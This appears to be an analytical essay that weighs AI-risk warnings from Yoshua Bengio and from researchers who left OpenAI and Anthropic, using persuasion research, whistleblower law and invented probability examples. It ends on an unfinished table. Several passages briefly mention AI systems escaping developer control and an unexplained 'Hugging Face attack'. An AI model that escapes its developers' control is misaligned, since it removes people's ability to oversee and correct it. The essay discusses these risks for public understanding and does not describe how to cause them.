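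On 8 October, Bengio asked safety-minded employees of frontier AI companies to leave. His open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), published by the newsletter Transformer, addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He wrote that he had long engaged in "motivated reasoning", or believing what one needs to believe. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time, so that he could keep doing work he loved. After ChatGPT, he could no longer convince himself of this. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, on the fatalism that kept colleagues in their jobs.

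In the 2023 essay, Bengio gave a good deal of space to the evidence that had misled him, which was AI systems too weak to seem threatening, and said he had "somehow" looked the other way. In the 2026 letter, he mostly blamed his own psychology. The later version suits a letter to people he suspects of the same self-deception, and it may also be truer, since people often understand their motives only later. But it makes his old view sound less reasonable than it was. In 2019 many well-informed people thought human-level AI was far off.

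He did not condemn those who stay, and he admitted that they have far more information and resources than the public. Within a week he and Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

### Why audiences believe converts

Psychologists have tested whether a convert is more persuasive than someone who has always held the same view. Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, gave participants a message against drinking alcohol, attributed to either a former alcoholic or a lifelong teetotaller. The former alcoholic's message came in four versions, which varied whether he spoke in the first or third person and whether he had once drunk about as much as the participant or far more.

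Participants rated the former alcoholic and his message more favourably than the teetotaller and his in all four versions, even when the wording was identical. They also preferred the first person to the third, and the extreme drinker to the moderate one. This pattern suggests that Bengio should be very persuasive, since he talks about his own life and was as deeply involved in AI as anyone. But participants may have been responding to the former alcoholic's experience of heavy drinking, which the teetotaller lacked, rather than to his change of mind.

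Lyons and colleagues separated these better by using the same speaker throughout. Mark Lynas is a British environmentalist who campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops and later supported them. In the spring of 2017, the researchers randomly assigned 727 American adults to watch one of three videos cut from a talk he gave in 2013. In the first, he only argued for GM crops. In the second, he described his old beliefs, called them myths and gave his new ones. The third added his account of how he changed his mind. He had noticed that he relied on science when he campaigned about the climate but ignored it when he campaigned about crops.

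The researchers tested two explanations. A convert might seem more trustworthy because admitting a mistake is hard, or a convert's arguments might seem stronger because the speaker raises and answers objections to them. The researchers asked viewers about GM crops, then how credible Lynas was and how strong his arguments were.

Viewers of either conversion video rated the arguments about 0.28 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than viewers of the plain one. Each extra point went with a rise of 0.53 on the scale of attitudes to GM crops. Multiplying the two gives an effect through argument ratings of about 0.15, or a fifth of the typical spread in people's attitudes. The effect through credibility was about 0.01. Lyons and colleagues reported this as no effect, although their published interval for the longer video just excludes zero. Explaining how Lynas changed his mind made no measurable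 difference.

They concluded that converts persuade through strong arguments and not through trust. The claim about strong arguments is less secure. Viewers gave their opinion of GM crops before they rated the arguments, and one measure of an argument's strength was whether it "helped me feel confident about GM crops". People who already liked GM crops would have scored high on both. Unlike the plain video, the conversion videos also included objections and answers, which tend to make a message more persuasive whoever delivers it. And 54 per cent of those who saw the plain video also thought that Lynas had changed his mind, which made the comparison less clear.

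The finding about trust is better supported, because the conversion videos barely changed how credible viewers thought Lynas was. It conflicts with a 1973 experiment by Dutton, which Lyons and colleagues summarise. In that experiment, speakers who had broken with their organisation's line were more trusted and more persuasive than those who repeated it. Losing one's place in an organisation is a visible sacrifice, and viewers may not have seen Lynas's talk as one. A convert probably persuades mainly by answering objections that the audience shares, and also gains trust when people can see what the convert gave up. Bengio's FAQ is a good example of answering such objections, but he has given up less that people can see than someone who left a job.

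These results may not apply to Bengio. Lynas moved from opposing a technology to supporting it, and towards the scientific consensus. Lyons and colleagues warn that a shift from favouring something to opposing it might work differently. Bengio's shift was closer to that kind, and experts disagree on the question he changed his mind about. Neither experiment tested whether converts are right, and a convert to a false belief can also answer objections fluently.

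### From his change of mind to the evidence

Many people who hear that Bengio changed his mind conclude that the evidence must be strong. This is sensible up to a point. His career, his reputation and his sense of himself as a benefactor all gave him reasons to stay unworried, so whatever changed his mind must have been powerful.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. As an invented example, suppose a scientist in Bengio's position had a 30 per cent chance of changing his mind if AI were gravely dangerous, and a 10 per cent chance if it were not. The ratio would be three, and someone who had put the probability of grave danger at 5 per cent should raise it to about 14 per cent. The real ratio depends on how likely Bengio would have been to change his mind if AI were safe.

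Bengio might fairly easily have changed his mind even in a world where advanced AI turns out to be easy to control, because he was moved by how capable ChatGPT was, and it would have been just as capable in that world. His conversion is therefore good evidence that AI advanced faster than a leading expert had expected. It is much weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of AI, because he had already met that argument in Russell's draft and did not claim in 2023 to have found a better one. The agents' behaviour in 2026 is more direct evidence about control, and would be even if Bengio had never changed his mind.

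The other two winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton and Yann LeCun, saw the same chatbot, but only Hinton became alarmed. LeCun had argued in 2019 that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate "than horns do", and in 2023 he still saw no point in regulating research. News coverage hides this sort of disagreement because a scientist who changes his mind is usually more newsworthy than one who doesn't. Bengio's change of mind was also not fully independent of Hinton's. The two are old friends, and Bengio's essay relies on a May 2023 talk by Hinton for the point that computers can share what they learn far faster than people can.

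People who change their minds can also overcorrect, for example by exaggerating a danger they are ashamed of having ignored. Bengio's record gives only modest support to the suspicion that he has done this. In 2023 he said he hoped superhuman AI was still decades away, and wrote that certainty of doom was incompatible with an open mind. In January 2026 he publicly expressed more hope, which someone who was overcorrecting would find hard to do.

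A stronger objection is that the psychology behind his old view could also be driving his new one. If he held the old view because it let him keep doing the work he loved, he may hold the new one because it makes his new work matter. He also worries about his grandson, and fear can bias a person as much as ambition can. Bengio acknowledged in 2023 that cognitive biases were "most likely still involved" in his thinking. Admitting a bias does not remove it, but he also published his reasoning in enough detail for others to look for mistakes. When he attributes motivated reasoning to people at the labs, he may well be right, but he first has to show that their views are wrong, because they could otherwise say the same about him.

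Bengio's organisation, LawZero, was also seeking money and staff. In February 2026 it was starting a campaign to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In July it announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA (LawZero, 2026). On 16 September, the day AFP published "We're losing control", it announced 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). When Bengio urged lab employees to quit in the October letter, he was running an organisation that might hire them. He mentioned a plan "to secure billions more" and told them that LawZero and groups like it lacked "people like you".

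None of this can explain why he changed his mind, because he did so two years before LawZero existed. LawZero is also a non-profit, and he could surely have earned more in industry. But it does give him a stake in what he says now, because it raises money most easily if donors believe both that the danger is grave and that LawZero knows what to do about it. Many other people have given evidence for the danger, but the case for LawZero's remedy depends much more on his word. He acknowledged to Goldman that few of the researchers who worry about catastrophe share his confidence in it.

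## Inside knowledge: researchers who leave AI companies

Employees of a frontier lab may have seen evidence that outsiders cannot examine, unlike the public evidence that changed Yoshua Bengio's mind. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that, given this access, it "seems reckless not to take them seriously", but also calls the warnings impossible to validate.

### What an employee can know

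The obvious example of inside knowledge is an unreleased model. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The employees working on it had known for eleven days and presumably also knew how the training was going.

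Staff also hear about incidents early, including some that the company may never announce. They know how many colleagues work on safety, how much computing power those colleagues get, and whether a manager has cut a test short to meet a launch date. They see plans and hear what executives say when no journalists are present.

All of this is inside information, which a person could learn only by working at the company. An insider's opinion is different, even when it appears in the same statement. If a brewer tells the town council that there is lead in the vats and that beer will ruin the town within ten years, the council can test for lead, but it should ask whether experience in brewing helps anyone predict a town's future.

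An opinion can still be indirect evidence of facts that the speaker has to keep secret. If a researcher becomes alarmed after seeing an unreleased model, that alarm is evidence about the model. The evidence is weaker if similar researchers who have not seen the model are just as alarmed, because the model then probably isn't the cause.

### OpenAI in 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves. According to The Next Web, the company promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, said in his farewell that he was confident it would build safe AI. Leike criticised the company in posts, writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products"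 and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Leike's complaint about computing power was inside information that other people could confirm or contradict. Within days, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its promised share. His remark about shiny products was a judgement about the company's priorities, which he was well placed to make because he had been asking its managers for resources. Sam Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike also called building smarter-than-human machines inherently dangerous, an opinion he could have held without working at OpenAI.

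That August, Fortune (2024) described an exodus of OpenAI researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in the spring, told the magazine that about half of roughly 30 such researchers had gone. The head count does not explain why they left. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists two senior people who left that year: John Schulman, who went to the rival lab Anthropic, and Lilian Weng, who later joined a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief. They might have been worried about safety or had better offers.

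Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left the company in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). His team had thought about the policies that the company and society would need. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. This was a judgement, though making such judgements had been part of his job. He also said he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree, which is inside information about what they believed.

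Meyer's article also covers Suchir Balaji, another former OpenAI researcher, who alleged that the company had broken copyright law in training its models. Balaji had helped collect the training data. His allegation combined a fact about what OpenAI did with an opinion about the law. A court can rule on both, but not on whether the world is ready for AGI.

When Rosie Campbell left Brundage's former team soon afterwards, she wrote that she could pursue safe AI more effectively from outside. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* concedes that she named no problem with OpenAI's safety policies, but then says they clearly fell short of her standards. She may well have thought so, but the claim is an inference from her departure, like many people's earlier inference that Hinton had left Google in protest.

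### From 2025 to the summer of 2026

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced in January 2025 that he had left and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He described his fear but revealed little about OpenAI that outsiders did not already know. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI later that year, made a more specific complaint. According to Wired, he told colleagues that their economic research team was turning into an advocacy arm. Outsiders would need an employee to tell them this, because they cannot see the studies a company chooses not to publish.

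In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" (quoted in Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). He meant a set of connected crises that included AI. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was to act on one's values inside the organisation, but he gave no example. The same month Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, gives the company's reason, that less cautious rivals would take over if it paused alone. Anyone could learn more about Anthropic by comparing the old and new policies than by reading Sharma's letter.

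Tech Brew (2026) took that month's series of departures from several companies as a sign of a wider ethical problem. But those leaving included two founders of Elon Musk's xAI. They said friendly goodbyes, and Musk implied he had pushed them out. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over how the company had handled a partnership with the US Department of Defense. The deal was public, but an employee could judge better than an outsider how much thought had gone into it.

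In February OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that by mid-August Achiam had left, as had Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. OpenAI said its latest reorganisation would give safety work a more direct role in decisions about models and launches. The frequent reorganisations are visible from outside, but judging whether they weakened safety work requires inside knowledge.

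### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

Coxon was a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics at Cambridge. He had worked for three years on pretraining rather than on a safety team. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023, where Gizmodo says he worked on GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he thought it more cautious. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there four months and that his shares would have vested in another two. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) dates the move to July, which would mean he had been there only two months, but his own figure seems more likely to be right.

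Accounts also differ on when he resigned. Nolan says Monday, but AFP dates his statement to 8 September, a Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he posted late that day. Some copies of the posts are dated 9 September, probably because of time zones. He had given the Wall Street Journal the story before he posted.

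In seven posts on X, Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI much more capable than any person, and a self-improving system would help to design its own successors. He expected that such systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear to him in private.

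He criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first despite the risk. He called this a hubristic gamble that people should not launch from a private company's Slack, a workplace messaging program. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down together, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving the models' abilities. He ended by asking lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

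Coxon gave more of his reasons the next day in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME interview with Booth (2026) that The Bhutanese reprinted. He left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control, not because of any single breakthrough. As evidence of faster progress in mathematics, he cited the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which OpenAI had just announced it had solved after running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. He cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that progress was not under control. Asked whether he regretted his work, he said "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

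He told TIME that Anthropic's staff debated the danger openly. OpenAI was more guarded, partly, he thought, because people there leaked so much that candid discussion was difficult. It also had many more people who were there just for money or hadn't really thought about the stakes. He had discussed his decision with many colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry was taking significant risks. He said most of them stayed because they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

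Both events he gave as reasons were public, and he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule or hiding an incident. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was making a moral judgement about joining the race at all. It may be a good judgement, but many people who have never worked at a lab have made it too.

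Mills still ended her article by placing Coxon among people who had seen AI's "peak capabilities up close" and were warning about them. The headline calls him a whistleblower. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the same word in a demand reported in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He wanted Anthropic to postpone its stock-market listing until someone could investigate Coxon's claims, though it is hard to say what an investigator would have looked for.

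Coxon did disclose what his colleagues believed. He said that people who sounded calm in interviews were frightened in private, which the public could not have known. If this is true, it answers the suspicion that the companies' warnings are advertising. His colleagues could also confirm or deny it.

### The colleagues who stayed

Some of them confirmed it within hours. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He also said the risk from current models was low.

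Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He said that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He wrote that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible people. They can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. Their plan, as far as they have one, is to build AI systems that can align their successors better than people can align today's systems. Marks stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

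Current and former staff of other companies also agreed. Alex Turner said he had left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team wrote, also in a personal capacity, that the industry needed to slow down. By then, about 1,400 employees of frontier labs had signed a July letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

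Anthropic told CNBC that it had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, that its models had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and that it was the first lab to publish a framework for reducing catastrophic risks. These claims don't contradict Coxon, because a reader could accept all of them and still think the company should stop.

Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for aligning a superintelligence is probably the most informative statement in the exchange. It concerns the present, and as head of alignment science, he would know if Anthropic had such a plan. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had little to gain from the admission.

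Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is a weaker kind of evidence. It covers the next ten years, while the claim he was endorsing, Coxon's, was about the end of the decade, less than four and a half years away. It also does not seem to depend on secret information. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when asked about losing control of AI. Those researchers answered before ChatGPT came out, and most did not work at a frontier lab. The survey set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is more worried than they were, but people evidently don't need access to unreleased models to arrive at a figure of this size.

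The replies therefore make it very likely that Coxon described his colleagues' fears accurately. They are much weaker evidence that the fears are justified, because people who share an office and read the same papers can share the same mistakes. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher outside the companies, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but said he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. Newport, a critic of the warnings, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. That is a secondhand memory of one unnamed person, but if it is accurate, working at OpenAI did not stop the engineer from being badly wrong.

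### Joe Benton and David Robinson

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and three days after the posts he published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the risks of what they were building. He also wrote that Hubinger, his former manager, meant what he said about the 10 per cent and had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. Benton offered this as proof of Hubinger's sincerity, and it is, but it also means that Hubinger's worry began well before he could have seen any of today's models.

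Benton made one judgement that draws on his time inside Anthropic. He thought it was partly luck that the company had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Someone who has worked on a company's safety team can tell luck from good precautions better than an outsider can, but Benton did not describe any near miss that would let readers judge for themselves.

His main argument was that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, to report near misses as well as incidents, and to let independent assessors check whether they kept to their own safety frameworks. With these measures, the public would depend less on resignations to find out what was going on.

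David Robinson made his resignation from OpenAI public on 3 October in an essay in The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his central argument that OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. A week later, he repeated that the culture was broken in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI responded that it kept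 strengthening its safety and security practices.

OpenAI has described its own method in much the same way, calling it "iterative deployment", and the Hugging Face breach that Robinson cited was already public. His inside knowledge helps in judging whether the gaps between launches left enough time for care. After 12 safety reports he should know this as well as anyone, and OpenAI's general reply did not dispute what he said about it. Robinson and Leike made similar complaints two years apart about how the company worked, each based on what he had seen. Their two accounts together support the charge against OpenAI better than either could alone.

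### Exit, voice and loyalty

In October, Bengio appealed to safety-minded staff to quit, taking one side of an argument that Coxon's colleagues were already having. The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this argument in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, discourages them from leaving and gives voice more time to work. Managers pay more attention to complaints from people who might otherwise leave.

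Hirschman observed that an organisation can get worse when its best critics leave. If the parents who care most about education are the first to move their children out of a poor state school, the school loses the people most likely to demand improvements. Likewise, if a lab's most worried researchers resign, it may go on building the same models with staff who are less concerned about the risks. Researchers who stay can also run experiments on systems that outsiders cannot access and object to a launch before it happens.

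Staying also risks complicity and silence. A researcher who stays is helping the company, and if the work contributes to a catastrophe, good intentions will not undo it. Benton described colleagues who felt trapped between leaving their places to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. The fatalism Coxon described comes close to staying loyal without speaking up.

Hirschman also discussed harms that nobody can escape by leaving. Unlike a customer who stops going to a bad restaurant, a researcher who leaves Anthropic still lives in a world that its models affect. This is a real reason to stay for as long as staying might help, but Hirschman noticed that it can justify staying for ever, because the worse the organisation becomes, the more important it seems to have a decent person inside. He was thinking of American officials who kept their posts during the Vietnam War.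 Anthropic applied the same reasoning to itself as a company when it dropped its pledge to halt.

Where departing researchers go also matters. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks, so OpenAI lost a leading safety researcher to a competitor. If enough people do this, a careless company loses talent to its rivals and has a reason to be more careful. Coxon had made the same move but then decided that no company could do this work responsibly without a coordinated slowdown or government intervention. If he and others like him leave the industry, every lab loses some talent, and none has a particular reason to become more careful than the rest.

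Hubinger and Marks showed that staff can stay and still speak publicly, at least at Anthropic that week. This weakens the charge that staying means silence, but not the charge of complicity. Outsiders have a harder time telling whether such employees change anything, because one who talks a manager out of a bad decision usually leaves no public trace. Benton's move to METR partly resolves the dilemma. He gives up an employee's access but hopes to regain some of it as an assessor, with freedom to report what he finds.

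### What employees may say

Lab employees normally sign confidentiality agreements, and trade secret law protects a company's technical methods whether they sign or not. Both restrict facts far more than opinions. A former researcher can say publicly that AI might kill everyone, but could be sued for describing an unreleased model's test results. This may be one reason so many resignation statements contain strong judgements and few new facts. A lack of detail therefore does not show whether the researcher has nothing more to tell or is barred from revealing something terrible.

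A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it uses only public facts. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement of this kind or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo was among those who had refused. OpenAI dropped the practice within days and released most former employees from the terms. Employees who left before then and didn't criticise the company may have kept quiet because they had signed or because they had no complaints.

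That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms, set up anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not punish staff who went public after those channels failed.

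California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act partly fills this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally.

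The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It applies only to reports made to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem, not to posts on X or articles in The Atlantic.

Federal law protects whistleblowers only for some kinds of reports. Securities law, for example, protects people who report suspected violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the commission's rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. This helps if a company has misled its investors, but not if it has told them the truth about a dangerous plan. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report serious dangers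 to public safety, even if no one has broken a law. AFP noted in September 2026 that no federal law regulated AI models.

Employees who share internal material risk their jobs. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, with no reported link to Robinson's exit. If the allegation is true, the company was enforcing a rule that most employers have, but the researchers' colleagues may still have concluded that it was safer to say less.

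### What documents add

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, took the risk of photographing thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before she left in 2021. She gave the copies to the Wall Street Journal, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress, and testified before a Senate committee that October.

One slide from Facebook's own research on Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." If Haugen had only described this from memory, Facebook could have answered that she was mistaken or had misunderstood. Because she had the slide, Facebook had to argue about what it meant. It replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues, and published the research with its own notes. The correction was substantial, because one in three of those girls is far fewer than one in three of all girls. Outsiders learned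 both the finding and its limits without having to rely on Haugen's word.

Documents can also mislead, because the person who copies them chooses which ones to copy. But unlike a resignation statement, they give the public evidence that doesn't rest solely on the word of the person who left. Leike's complaint about computing power would have been much harder to dismiss if it had come with a table of what his team had requested and received. The public would have had only Coxon's word for his account of private fear if his colleagues Hubinger and Marks had not publicly backed it.

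An AI lab's files are riskier to publish than Facebook's were, because they might show a rival how to train a better model or a criminal how to misuse one. An employee would therefore often do better to take them to a regulator or an independent assessor than to a newspaper. The files could establish what the company had tested, what it had found and what its managers did next, but even a complete set could not show whether a future system will turn against its developers.

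## What a warning costs or pays the person who gives it

When a departing employee brings no documents, people who cannot check the warning often ask what the employee lost by giving it. A brewer who tells the town that beer is ruining it will lose customers if the town agrees, so townspeople may conclude that the brewer spoke only because the warning is true. Such a warning is a statement against interest, meaning that the speaker loses money, standing or friends if people believe it.

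Courts reason in a similar way. Judges usually exclude hearsay, which is testimony about what somebody said outside court, because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. American federal courts make an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the remark was so damaging to their own money or liberty that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The Supreme Court narrowed this exception in 1994 in *Williamson v. United States*, in which a man caught with cocaine had admitted his own part and said that the drugs belonged to somebody else. The Court held that judges may admit only the remarks in such a confession that damage the speaker, since a liar can easily mix a falsehood with an embarrassing truth.

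It helps to judge each claim in a founder's speech about AI separately. "Our technology might kill everyone" is awkward for the company, which lends the claim some credibility. That credibility doesn't extend to a claim that isn't awkward for the company, such as "So a careful company like ours should build it first."

### Why surprise persuades

In 1966 the social psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. Participants read a newspaper interview in which Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano, a habitual criminal, argued either for stricter courts, which would be bad for him, or for more lenient ones. Other participants read the same arguments from a respected public official. When Napolitano argued for leniency, he persuaded nobody, and opinion moved slightly the other way. When he argued for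 stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official.

Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the experiment to illustrate how people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain. Readers' belief that a criminal knows a lot about crime cannot explain the difference, because Napolitano knew just as much when he argued for leniency.

In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at what listeners infer. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes their experiment. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. A rapid change might put the company in financial trouble, and a gradual one might pollute the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of the rapid change. Some participants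 learned that he used to work with industry, others that he used to work with environmentalists. Some learned that he was speaking to the company's workers, others that he was speaking to environmentalists and businessmen who lived off tourism.

The researchers distinguished two reasons to doubt a speaker. A speaker with a knowledge bias believes what he says, but his background has distorted his view of the facts. A speaker with a reporting bias may see the facts accurately but shade them to please the audience. When the candidate had an environmentalist past, participants judged him sincere but thought his view was slanted. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants judged him insincere. He was less persuasive in both cases. He was most persuasive when he went against his background or his audience, because participants then concluded that the facts about the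 river had convinced him.

People expect employees of an AI company to speak well of it, so someone who quits and criticises the company removes the suspicion of a reporting bias, but not of a knowledge bias. A researcher who feared AI for years, joined a safety team because of that fear and then left in alarm is open to the same suspicion as the environmentalist candidate who speaks up for the river. Jacob Coxon is harder to suspect of this bias, because he had worked on making Anthropic's models more capable.

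Wood also ran a follow-up in which a student took an expected or an unexpected position on restricting pornography on campus. Participants who read the unexpected position remembered fewer of his arguments than those who knew nothing about his background. Wood argued that they paid less attention to what he said because they had a clear sign he was unbiased. The topic did not matter much to them. In a 1975 experiment on topics that did, including the job market for graduates, Eagly and Chaiken found that people remembered more from a surprising speaker. Someone casually reading about a resignation is probably closer to Wood's participants, and may remember that a researcher gave up a fortune but not why.

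Anyone who believes a warning because it is surprising coming from that speaker also assumes they have thought of every other reason the speaker might have for giving it. A departing employee may have quarrelled with a manager or have a better job waiting. People who take AI catastrophe seriously admire a principled resignation, so resigning can cost a researcher money and also bring new friends.

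### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Most of these losses are hard to measure, but Kokotajlo's potential loss can be estimated in dollars. When he left OpenAI in spring 2024, he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, which put his shares at risk for a few weeks. The New York Times valued them at about $1.7 million, and he said they made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo kept his vested shares in the end. Once the agreements became public, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so.

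His sacrifice still counts as evidence, because what matters is what he expected when he decided. He could not have known that a journalist would get hold of the paperwork, or that the company would back down within days. He now holds shares that should rise if OpenAI does well, and he has continued to criticise it, so his warnings still go against his financial interest, though much less than in April 2024.

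He gave up $1.7 million to keep the freedom to criticise OpenAI, which is slightly different from giving a warning. Someone who objects to gagging agreements on principle might refuse one with nothing damaging to report. But he soon used that freedom, and few people would give up most of their family's wealth for a freedom they did not intend to use.

Kokotajlo's refusal is therefore excellent evidence that he meant what he said. He had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI before he joined OpenAI in 2022. The refusal is much weaker evidence for the estimate he gave the Times that June, a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, because people fairly often give up a lot for false beliefs, and how much they give up shows how strongly they hold them.

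### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference it can make what a speaker stands to lose by speaking. Before anyone speaks, we give a probability of 20 per cent to the hypothesis that the speaker has seen good grounds for alarm.

Suppose that warning the public is expensive for an ordinary employee, who has to resign to do it. Of those who have seen good grounds, 10 per cent resign and warn. Of those who have not, 1 per cent do so anyway, because they are mistaken, angry or unusually anxious. Founders can warn without giving up anything much, and may even gain from it, so 60 per cent of those with good grounds warn and so do 40 per cent of those without. For a thousand people of each kind, the results are:

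| | Employees who leave | Founders |
|---|---|---|
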